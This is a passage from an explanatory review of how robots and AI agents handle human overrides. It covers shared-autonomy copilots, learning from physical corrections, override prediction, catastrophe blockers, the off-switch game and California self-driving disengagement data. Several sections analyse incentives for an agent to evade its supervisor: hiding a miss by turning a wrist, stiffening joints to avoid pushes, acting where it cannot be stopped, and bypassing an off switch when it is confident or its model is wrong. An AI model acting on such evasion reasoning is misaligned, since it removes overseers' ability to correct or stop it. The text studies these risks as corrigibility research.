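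The copilot doesn't simply take the action with the highest value. It first discards actions that are much worse than the best one, keeping only those that satisfy

$$Q(a)-Q_{\min}\ \ge\ (1-\tau)\,(Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}),$$

where $Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the values of the best and worst actions and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Among the remaining actions, it picks the one closest to the pilot's command. If the worst action is worth 0, the best 10, and $\tau$ is 0.6, every action worth at least 4 is acceptable. A command worth 5 goes through unchanged, while the copilot replaces a command worth 3 with the most similar acceptable one. Reddy and colleagues designed it this way because people steer by watching the effects of their own actions. If the machine keeps ignoring their commands, the commands get worse.

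In the first tests, programs played the pilot in a version of Lunar Lander where only the pilot knew the landing site. The copilot raised a slow-reacting pilot's rate of successful landings from 15% to 29% and cut its crash rate from 75% to 19%. The copilot alone hardly ever found the site.

Twelve people then each flew 30 episodes alone and 30 with a copilot. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot. They still found it somewhat inconsistent and said it steadied the lander too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

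Four other people flew a real drone and had to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object known only to them. The researchers made the tolerance all-or-nothing, so the drone carried out any command the pilot gave, and the copilot flew only when the pilot pressed no keys. The pilots learned to turn the camera towards the object and then release the keys. They succeeded more often than they had alone, though four people are too few to establish much.

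People can like assistance that improves their performance. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people tried to land a drone on one of nine platforms where depth was hard to judge. An assistant that didn't know which platform they wanted raised their success rate from 51.4% to 98.2%. The participants also rated the task as less demanding with the assistant and preferred having it.

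Task difficulty may explain the different reactions. People who fail half their landings have more to gain from help than people who can already pick up a cup and only get faster at it. That would fit Dragan and Srinivasa's results for hard and easy tasks, but the studies also differ in their robots, controls and participants. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) describes a more general pattern. When the machine takes the person's command as an input and chooses the action itself, as in hindsight optimisation and Reddy and colleagues' method, users report less comfort than with blending, even when they perform better.

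A person who is uncomfortable because they feel they have lost control may push back against a robot that is doing the right thing. A system that infers goals from overrides will then treat those pushes as evidence of what the person wants.

### Learning from a push

People also correct robots by hand. Someone sitting next to a robot arm that is carrying their coffee too high can push the arm down. The most common controller for this, *impedance control*, makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way when the person pushes and returns to the same path when they let go. The controller treats the push as a disturbance, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

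Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treat the push as information about the task's objective. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the fuller account of the method. The robot scores a path $\xi$ by adding up its features, such as closeness to the table or tilt of the cup, each multiplied by a weight:

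$$R(\xi)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi).$$

$\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the path $\xi$, and $\theta$ lists their weights. The person knows the right weights, but the robot has only an estimate, $\hat\theta$.

When someone pushes the arm, learning takes three steps:

1. The robot works out the path that the person seems to want, $\xi_h$. It bends its planned path $\xi_r$ in the direction of the push, smoothly and without moving the two ends.
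2. It compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights accordingly:

$$\hat\theta\ \leftarrow\ \hat\theta+\eta\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change.

3. It plans a new path with the new weights, and follows that path after the person lets go.

If the push raises closeness to the table from 0.2 to 0.6 and $\eta$ is 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. The arm then stays lower for the rest of the trip, including over parts of the table that the person never pushed it towards.

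In a simulation where a person wanted a robot arm to avoid a laptop, the arm needed more corrections when it just followed the path bent by each push than when it learned new weights from the pushes. The learning arm avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. Following the bent path would be easier, but it improves only the stretch around each push, whereas new weights change the whole route.

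The arm still resists a little while it learns. Losey and colleagues designed it this way so that people can feel where the robot is planning to move. If the arm gave way completely, people couldn't tell whether it needed another correction.

### Does the robot that learns do better?

Losey and colleagues compared the two treatments of a push in a study with ten people who had technical backgrounds but had never used that robot. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup in three tasks, starting each with a wrong objective, so it let the cup tilt in one, carried it too high in another and carried it over a laptop in the third. Participants had to correct the arm with as little effort as possible. Each did every task twice with ordinary impedance control and twice with learning.

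With learning, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one. All three differences were highly significant. The questionnaire used a seven-point scale on which higher scores are better:

| What participants rated | Push as disturbance | Push as information |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
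| The robot worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The learning robot was far more popular but no more predictable. One participant thought a hard enough push sometimes made it switch to "another mode".

People therefore disliked the extra autonomy in Javdani and colleagues' study but liked it here. One possible reason is that the arm with impedance control was easy to outperform because it started with the wrong objective and could never improve, whereas Javdani and colleagues' participants compared two systems that both worked.

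The study's conditions also made it easier for the robot to learn. The researchers chose the right behaviour and demonstrated it before each task, so participants didn't have to work out their own preferences. They also told participants to correct the robot, so nearly every push was deliberate. The results show that a robot can learn from deliberate pushes, but not how it would respond to accidental ones, such as when someone brushes past it in a kitchen.

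### Changing one feature at a time

Even a deliberate push can have unintended effects. It is hard to lower a seven-jointed arm without also tilting the cup it is holding. Suppose the push that brought the arm closer to the table also raised the tilt feature from 0.1 to 0.2. The update then adds 0.05 to the weight on tilt, so the robot begins to favour tilting the coffee, and the person has to correct what their own push taught it.

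Losey and colleagues' solution is to assume that each push is meant to change only one feature. The robot updates the weight of the feature that changed the most, in this case closeness to the table, and leaves the other weights alone. The person can still change a different feature with the next push. In a simulation with a clumsy user who tended to pull the arm towards their own body, this method reduced the number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

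Twelve people then tried both versions on a real arm. In one task, only the height was wrong, and in the other, both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong. In both tasks, changing one feature at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time version also ended with a more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, that version did better on the cup's angle but worse on the height, the only feature people were trying to fix.

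The refinement didn't significantly reduce the force or time people used to make corrections, and the arm's paths during the task were about equally good overall with or without it. Its main benefit was to preserve what the robot already had right.

The method still treats each push as separate evidence, but people often make several connected pushes. For instance, a person might lower the arm, then straighten the cup because lowering the arm tilted it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach to learn from the whole sequence.

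### When the guess is wrong

All of these methods assume that the person's input reveals something about their goal and that the robot can represent that goal, but either assumption can be wrong.

The simplest failure is learning from an accidental push. A robot that treats every push as information will change its objective when someone bumps its arm. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) has the robot estimate how relevant a push is to the features in its model, so a push that doesn't fit any of them should have little effect. This can't catch every accident, because a bump that lowers the arm looks the same as a request to carry the cup lower.

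A push can also be deliberate but concern something missing from the robot's list. Bayes' rule hides this problem because it only compares the listed goals with one another. Suppose the operator wants a block that the robot doesn't know about, and makes a movement that has a probability of 1% for someone who wants the cup and 0.1% for someone who wants the canteen. Neither goal explains the movement well. But starting from equal probabilities, the robot becomes 91% confident that the operator wants the cup:

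$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.001}\approx0.91.$$

The robot then helps the person towards the wrong object, and the more the person resists, the more misleading evidence it collects. No amount of input can teach the robot that the person wants the block, because a goal that isn't on its list has a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise.

The remedy is to check how well the best goal explains the person's input, as well as whether it beats the others. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that does this. When none of its known goals fits, the robot gives full control back to the person, watches how they do the task, and adds the new goal to its list. In the paper's tests, the method worked about as well as earlier systems on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Returning control also improves the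 data, because the person is no longer reacting to unwanted help.

Other kinds of feedback can fill some of the gaps. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines pushes with full demonstrations and people's choices between alternatives. In simulations and a user study, the robot learned more accurately than with earlier methods, particularly when the objective was new or unexpected. Asking supervisors to describe their corrections in words, as Bahety and colleagues do, also helps.

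People also adapt to the robot, but most goal-inference methods assume that they steer as if they were alone. People give less input once they learn that the robot will do most of the work, which leaves it with less evidence of their goal. When they are fighting a wrong guess, they exaggerate their movements in ways they never would alone. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that aggressive help after a wrong guess therefore corrupts the examples the robot learns from, while timid help is too weak for hard tasks.

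The researchers also noticed that people steer in different ways even at the start. Some head straight for an object, while others move in one direction at a time, which can look like a detour. The researchers suggest that the robot should adjust its cost model to each user. It could also display its current guess, so that people learn which movements make their intentions clear.

The last problem is overconfidence. A robot that infers the goal from the arm's path may count its own help as evidence. Suppose it is 75% sure the operator wants the cup and moves left while the operator does nothing. If it treats that movement like a push from the operator, it becomes 90% sure, and after two more such movements, 99%. The operator would then have to push right five times before the canteen became more likely than the cup, and the arm would resist them until then. Javdani and colleagues avoid this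 by updating the probabilities only from the joystick input. A limit on $\alpha$, as in the timid mode, also prevents a confident but mistaken robot from taking over completely.

### Effects on the two incentives

Treating overrides as evidence removes one common reason for a robot to avoid them. In Losey and colleagues' method, a push changes the weights but doesn't count as a penalty in the robot's plans, so the robot gains nothing by staying out of the person's reach. If nobody pushes, the planned and corrected paths are identical and the weights stay the same, so the robot doesn't treat a distracted person's inaction as approval. Javdani and colleagues' robot also leaves its goal probabilities unchanged when the joystick is idle.

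This depends on how the robot plans. Losey and colleagues first define an ideal version of the problem, in which the reward is

$$r=\theta\cdot\phi-\lambda\lVert u_h\rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises the person's effort $u_h$. A robot that solved this problem exactly would account for future pushes, which could create both incentives.

A robot that learns from pushes might provoke one to gain information. Suppose the robot thinks two objects are equally likely to be the right one, and going to the wrong one carries a penalty of 10. Guessing then has an expected penalty of 5. If the effort of a push counts as a penalty of 1, the robot does better to hesitate until the person pushes it the right way. Once the robot is 95% sure, guessing has an expected penalty of only 0.5 and the incentive disappears, unlike an incentive to provoke rescues.

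A robot that is sure of its objective, by contrast, learns nothing from a push and only spends effort dealing with it. If it can prevent pushes by stiffening its joints or moving out of reach, it has a reason to do so, even if its objective is wrong. The same link between uncertainty and deference is central to the off-switch game, a simple model of an agent that decides whether to let a person turn it off.

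Losey and colleagues' working system avoids both incentives because it uses the same shortcut as hindsight optimisation. It plans as if it will soon have the true objective, so it gains nothing by provoking a push for information. It also plans as if it will finish the task alone, so its plans don't rely on rescues or try to prevent pushes. In the mug example, it would value the quick grasp at 5 rather than 9.05. The system needed the shortcut because the exact problem is too hard to solve in real time. Faster planning methods could make the shortcut unnecessary and bring the incentives back.

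Reddy and colleagues' copilot doesn't have this protection. It treats the pilot as part of the environment, so its values reflect whatever the pilot will do next, including rescues. Those values are appropriate if the same pilot will always be there, but may be wrong for anyone else. One simulated pilot steered towards the landing site but never used the main engine. It succeeded 46% of the time with a copilot trained alongside it, 10% of the time with one trained alongside a pilot that made random errors, and never with one trained alongside a slow pilot.

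## Predicting overrides before they happen

A robot that can predict an override can respond before anyone touches the controls. Suppose the mug arm's software estimates a 50% chance that the supervisor will take over after a quick grasp. The arm can line up with the mug first or ask the supervisor for help before it moves, or a separate program can block the grasp. But the arm can also use that prediction to evade the supervisor, by turning its wrist to hide a miss.

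### What people expect the robot to do

Someone watching a robot arm swing towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter will probably take over. They are less likely to bother if the jar is plastic, or if they expect the arm to steer round it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turn these observations into a formula. If the person would take action $a_h$ in state $s$, the probability that they step in is

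$$P(\text{override}\mid s,a_h)=\Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-c\Big).$$

$Q$ is the value of an action, and $\hat\pi$ is the person's *mental model* of the robot, meaning what they think it will do. The formula uses the action the person expects because people usually have to decide before they see the real one. The constant $c$ is the effort of stepping in. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

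In an invented example, steering round the jar is worth 5, hitting a glass jar is worth 1 and hitting a plastic one is worth 4:

| Situation | Expected value of the robot's action | Effort | Chance of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass jar, person thinks a collision is 50% likely | 3 | 1 | 84% |
| Plastic jar, same expectation | 4.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Glass jar, person trusts the robot to avoid it | 5 | 1 | 16% |
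| Glass jar, collision 50% likely, controller out of reach | 3 | 3 | 16% |

The robot doesn't know these values, but it can do without them. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. The difference between two values then equals the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s).$$

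The chance of an override now depends only on the effort, the person's policy $\pi_h$ and their mental model of the robot.

Training fits two neural networks together. One represents the mental model, and the other represents the person's policy in the formula and becomes the robot's new policy. Half of the training loss penalises wrong predictions of whether the person stepped in, and the other half trains the policy to reproduce the corrections. When the person didn't step in, training lowers the predicted chance of an override, partly by making the policy favour the action the person expected from the robot. When the person did step in, training moves the policy away from that action. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

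The loss rewards accurate forecasts rather than fewer overrides, so, like pure imitation, it gives the robot no direct incentive to avoid or provoke them.

In four simulated tasks, MILE did at least as well as five other methods, including HG-DAgger and RLIF, with the same number of interventions. But the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which gave MILE an advantage. A fairer test used a real arm, which had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm's starting policy couldn't do this. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the arm trained with MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the copying methods hardly improved.

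Ten people then supervised the same task. MILE predicted their overrides better than a plain neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicts no override. That rule is a reasonable comparison because people were in control only 30 to 40% of the time.

The formula uses only the present state, but people often wait to see whether a robot recovers, as the progress-based model of intervention assumes. Korkmaz and Bıyık name this as a limitation. They also assume that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. Their participants watched three runs before starting, but a newcomer might take over from a robot that was about to do the right thing. The researchers set the effort $c$ by hand for each task, so a designer can't use the formula to predict how often people will intervene in a new task.

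### Robots that ask for help

A robot that can predict its own failures can ask a person to take over instead of waiting for them to step in. ThriftyDAgger, from 2022, is an early example. It hands control to a person when the situation is unfamiliar or risky, taking into account a budget for the person's time. The person no longer has to watch constantly, which people do badly, but the robot won't ask for help when it is confident and wrong.

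The price of a request determines how often a robot should make one. Suppose that success is worth 10, that a person always succeeds and that asking costs $c$. A robot that would succeed alone with probability $p$ should ask if

$$10-c>10p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<1-\frac{c}{10}.$$

If there is no penalty for asking, the robot should ask whenever it isn't certain to succeed, which gives it an incentive to provoke overrides. With a penalty of 1, it should ask when its chance of success is below 90%, and with a penalty of 8, only when that chance is below 20%.

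### Handing the rescue to a machine

Many takeovers happen because the robot is stuck, not because it is in danger. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built an automated helper for these cases that works alongside HIL-SERL. A person takes over when the helper can't solve the problem.

The helper estimates progress $V_t$ on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. It then scores the last eight steps, where $\Delta V$ is the change in progress from one step to the next:

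$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^i\,\big(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\big).$$

A step that makes less than 0.005 progress raises the score, and recent steps count most. The helper takes over when a network's estimate of this score reaches 0, which happens when recent progress averages less than 0.005 per step. Two reported successful runs took 42 and 95 steps, averaging about 0.024 and 0.011 progress per step, so the robot has to slow to half its normal pace or less before the helper takes over.

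To recover, the helper searches a store of past runs for the most similar moment and moves the arm towards a better state the robot reached later in that run. Deng and colleagues trained the progress estimate on successful and failed runs, not on people's decisions to step in. The helper therefore detects when the robot is stuck, which predicts overrides only to the extent that people step in for that reason.

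They tested the system on five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with a failure predictor | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The share of human-controlled steps fell by 57%. The gain in success is less certain, because it is seven more successes in 100 test attempts. The figures for human control also don't include the work of recording the earlier runs that the helper learned from.

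The helper works better with stored recovery targets than with only the ability to tell when to step in. In a test on two tasks, removing the targets lowered the robot's success rate from 95% to 85%, even though the helper recognised stalls as accurately as before.

UniIntervene's helper doesn't change as the robot improves, so its judgement of when to step in can become outdated. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the October successor, learns when to help as the robot trains. A scheduler gives control to the robot's policy, to a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, or to a program of movement and gripper commands for the task. The scheduler receives the task reward minus a penalty for using either helper. Reliable helpers could keep the policy from ever acting alone, so the system also reserves periods without help and lengthens them after repeated successes.

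In five tasks, people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 18.84% for UniIntervene and 54.03% for HIL-SERL, and success averaged about 90%. But the robot still had help for 56% of the steps, because the system replaced most of the human help with automated help. On one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%, so the robot didn't become dependent on help in that task. Without the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks tested, which suggests that the method needs a program that can already do much of the job.

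Intervention rates also varied widely between the two papers, although both come from the same laboratory and include a whiteboard-wiping task. With HIL-SERL, the operator was in control for 30.5% of the steps in one paper and 63.1% in the other.

Only the scheduler is penalized for using help. The policy still learns by HIL-SERL's rules, so its critic may overvalue mistakes that a helper repairs, as it can with a human operator. The stretches without help should reduce this problem because the policy then learns from mistakes that go unrepaired, though Lin and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately.

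### Learning what a person would have blocked

If a single mistake is unacceptable, correcting the agent afterwards is too late. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to block the actions that a person would have blocked. One of the researchers watched an agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours, replaced every action that would have led to a "catastrophe", and penalized the agent for each attempt. The blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over from the person permanently.

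The researchers themselves defined the catastrophes, which were moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had been rewarded in earlier training for moving into the forbidden area.

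A penalty without a blocker reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them. Even after mastering Pong, an agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses a learned behavior once it stops encountering the situations where it learned it. The attempts became much rarer only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning. A blocker of this kind therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

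The method partly failed in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Late in training, the agent reached situations unlike the blocker's examples, and deaths became almost as common as they were without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's training data, which cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, though it never reached zero.

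Human time is the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker has to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or about four and a half hours. But a trained agent attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days. The safer the agent already is, the more expensive it becomes to train a blocker for it.

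One remedy is to let the person rest until the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. Saunders and colleagues point out that the program that calls the person back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Their experiments also covered only catastrophes that the person could prevent by changing the agent's action at the last moment, so the person didn't need to be good at the game.

### The off-switch game

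*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot that could act without waiting for its supervisor's decision should wait. In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It has one possible action, worth an unknown amount $U$ to the person. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, or turn itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

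Suppose the robot estimates the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting then has an expected value of $0.6\times2-0.4\times3=0$. If the robot defers to a supervisor who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is worth +2, so deferring has an expected value of $0.6\times2=1.2$.

If the supervisor makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, the result depends on the robot's confidence:

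| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect supervisor | Defer to one who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.38 |

At 90% confidence, acting beats deferring to the fallible supervisor by 1.5 to 1.38. With confidence $p$ and error rate $e$, deferring is better than acting when

$$3(1-p)(1-e)>2pe.$$

The left side is the harm the supervisor is expected to prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost when they stop a good action. With a 20% error rate, the robot should stop deferring once it is more than about 86% confident.

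Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the general incentive to defer as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],0\big),$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. They prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

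The result depends on a link between the person's decision and the action's value. If the robot is 90% confident and a perfect supervisor stops it 10% of the time, deferring is worth 1.8. If the same 10% of stops come at random, like power cuts, deferring is worth $0.9\times1.5=1.35$, so the robot does better by acting, which is worth 1.5.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can rarely propose anything useful. This drawback grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

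### When deferring isn't guaranteed

A robot that declines to defer isn't always at fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that infers their preferences from all their orders can serve them better than one that always obeys, with the benefit coming entirely from the times it disobeys.

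This assumes that the robot has a good model of people. If the model leaves out something they care about, the robot obeys less than it should. If it includes things they don't care about, the robot obeys more than it needs to, which is usually the safer error. Milli and colleagues also suggest checking how the robot would respond to a person's first order. A robot that uses one standard method of estimating preferences should almost always follow that order. If it wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should simply obey. They advise erring on the side of obedience while models remain imperfect.

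*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a wrong model can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot scores the risky action as either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person communicates about their values. The bad outcome occurs 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the system can ever gain.

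Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the software always carries out a stop command, the expected result rises to 0.9, but the benefit can disappear if the robot can avoid situations where the command works. Carey concludes that a stop should depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on the robot's whole model of human values. Tests for wrong models, such as those Milli and colleagues propose, are useful but catch only some errors.

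Even a perfectly rational person can lack information that the robot has. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and only the user knows which operating system the computer runs:

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
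| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of $(5-1)/4=1$. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. So the best policy is for the assistant to act without asking half the time, even though it and the user want the same thing.

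Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to bypass a rational user if it can tell them everything it has observed. But partial communication can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less, and so can giving the user more information. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent that learns human preferences shuts down when it should, and one of them is that the agent knows what the person has observed.

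An agent can also mishear the person's answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that wants to book a hotel for a user named Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because the difference is so small, a chance of just over 1.2% of mishearing her answer makes asking the worse choice.

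Neth adds that the proof assumes that agents always value information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth says many people are cautious in this way and may want their machines to be too.

### Cooperation or evasion

The off-switch game also explains why one predictor can serve opposite purposes. Take two agents that both expect the supervisor to stop a certain action 40% of the time. One has the beliefs from the first example and thinks that the supervisor stops only bad actions. The other is certain that the action is worth +2 and regards every stop as a mistake:

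| Agent | Act under supervision | Act where the supervisor can't intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether the action is worth +2 or −3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Certain that it is worth +2 | 1.2 | 2 |

Both agents make the same forecasts, and acting under supervision is worth the same to each. But the uncertain agent loses 1.2 by evading the supervisor, while the certain one gains 0.8. An override, like a push on a robot arm, is useful information only to an agent that is unsure of its objective.

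*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents in general. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in an override, any drop in the chance of being overridden helps it, even if the goal is benign. Whether it then complies, makes itself indispensable or influences its supervisors depends on the downsides of each option. Clark stresses that this shows only that the incentive exists, not how strong it is or what any particular system will do.

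Like the mug arm, the uncertain agent has a reason to evade its supervisor if the penalty for overrides is large enough. Here the threshold is 3, where the expected penalty of $0.4\times3$ cancels the 1.2 the agent gains by acting under supervision. A predictor makes evasion easier because the agent can compare its options before anyone stops it.

Designers can also keep the override forecast out of the agent's planning, as in safely interruptible learners such as Q-learning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance". A separate program can still use the forecast, as long as the robot's policy is not rewarded for changing it.

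## What self-driving disengagement records show

The largest public record of people overriding machines comes from California, which began requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements in 2014. In 2020, these reports were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, but the companies filing them already questioned their value (Claims Journal, 2020). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) came to share their doubts and dropped the requirement in April 2026.

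### Who had to report, and what

Every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on California's public roads filed an annual disengagement report with the state's DMV, covering December to November. The rule counted only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. For each disengagement, the DMV asked for the initiator, the type of road, and a description that a non-technical person could understand. Companies also listed how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

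The reports left out a lot of driving, including simulation, private roads and testing in other states (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). The reporting rule also didn't apply to cars below Level 3, the lowest level at which a car does all the driving itself under some conditions, or to cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to carry paying passengers.

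Companies didn't have to report disengagements for miles driven under a deployment permit, and that exclusion has become the most important one. Waymo says its robotaxis had driven about 150 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area by June 2026. As a result of the exclusion, the records mostly describe cars that weren't yet ready for service, or ready cars in places new to them.

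### Rates for the last full year

Companies logged more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, about twice the 4.5 million reported for the year before in the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Nearly half of the 9 million miles had no safety driver.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published the figures for three companies in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

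| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 0.16 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 0.52 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 15.5 |

These are probably only the miles with a safety driver, because together they come close to the statewide total without the driverless miles.

Zoox drove three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo and 94 times as many as Nuro. But Zoox's figure is based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently, that count is compatible with a true average between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement. Chance alone therefore can't explain Zoox's lead over Waymo, but the size of the lead is very uncertain.

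Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, because it had more than twice as many disengagements and drove 25% fewer miles. Its cars may have become worse at driving, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a new vehicle or harder routes could also have lowered the average.

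Waymo's record is longer. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) reports that Waymo improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in a year. By 2020 the figure was 29,945, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). The 2025 figure is about a third lower than that, even though Waymo had since started to carry passengers without a driver. A likely reason is that the reports no longer include the easy miles. Once a car can handle an area alone, the company has less reason to test there with a safety driver, so the remaining test miles are the difficult ones.

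### How the rate changes when the car doesn't

The DMV says the reports are meant to give insight into each company's operations and "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It doesn't explain this warning, but there are at least three good reasons for it.

A company's miles per disengagement depend partly on its choice of routes. Suppose that two companies use identical cars, which need a takeover every 50,000 miles on freeways and every 5,000 miles in a city centre. (These numbers are invented.) If the first company does 80% of its driving on freeways and the rest in the city, it averages about 17,900 miles per disengagement. If the second does 80% in the city and the rest on freeways, it averages about 6,100, roughly a third as many.

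Companies also give their drivers different instructions about when to take over. Drivers who take over at the first doubt produce more disengagements than drivers who wait, including some where the car would have coped. But waiting leaves less time to prevent a crash, and drivers typically need a second or more to take control even when the car asks them to. Telling drivers to wait can therefore improve the published rate while making the test more dangerous. An inattentive driver, like the operator in Tempe, can have the same effect.

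The third reason is that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, as The Robot Report notes. Suppose safety drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles: 60 times for routine reasons, such as the end of a shift, 30 times because they have doubts, and 10 times because the car is about to do something dangerous. A simulation later predicts that two of those 10 would have ended in a collision.

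| What the company reports | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everything except routine takeovers | 40 | 2,500 |
| Takeovers it considers necessary for safety | 10 | 10,000 |
| Takeovers where a simulation predicts a collision | 2 | 50,000 |

The published rate varies by a factor of 50, and nothing about the driving has changed.

The old rule's wording fits the third row best, since it covered failures and takeovers required for safety. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old one as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which fits the first row. Since the department's own description doesn't match its rule, the dozens of companies reporting under it probably didn't all read it the same way.

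### Causes, initiators and crashes

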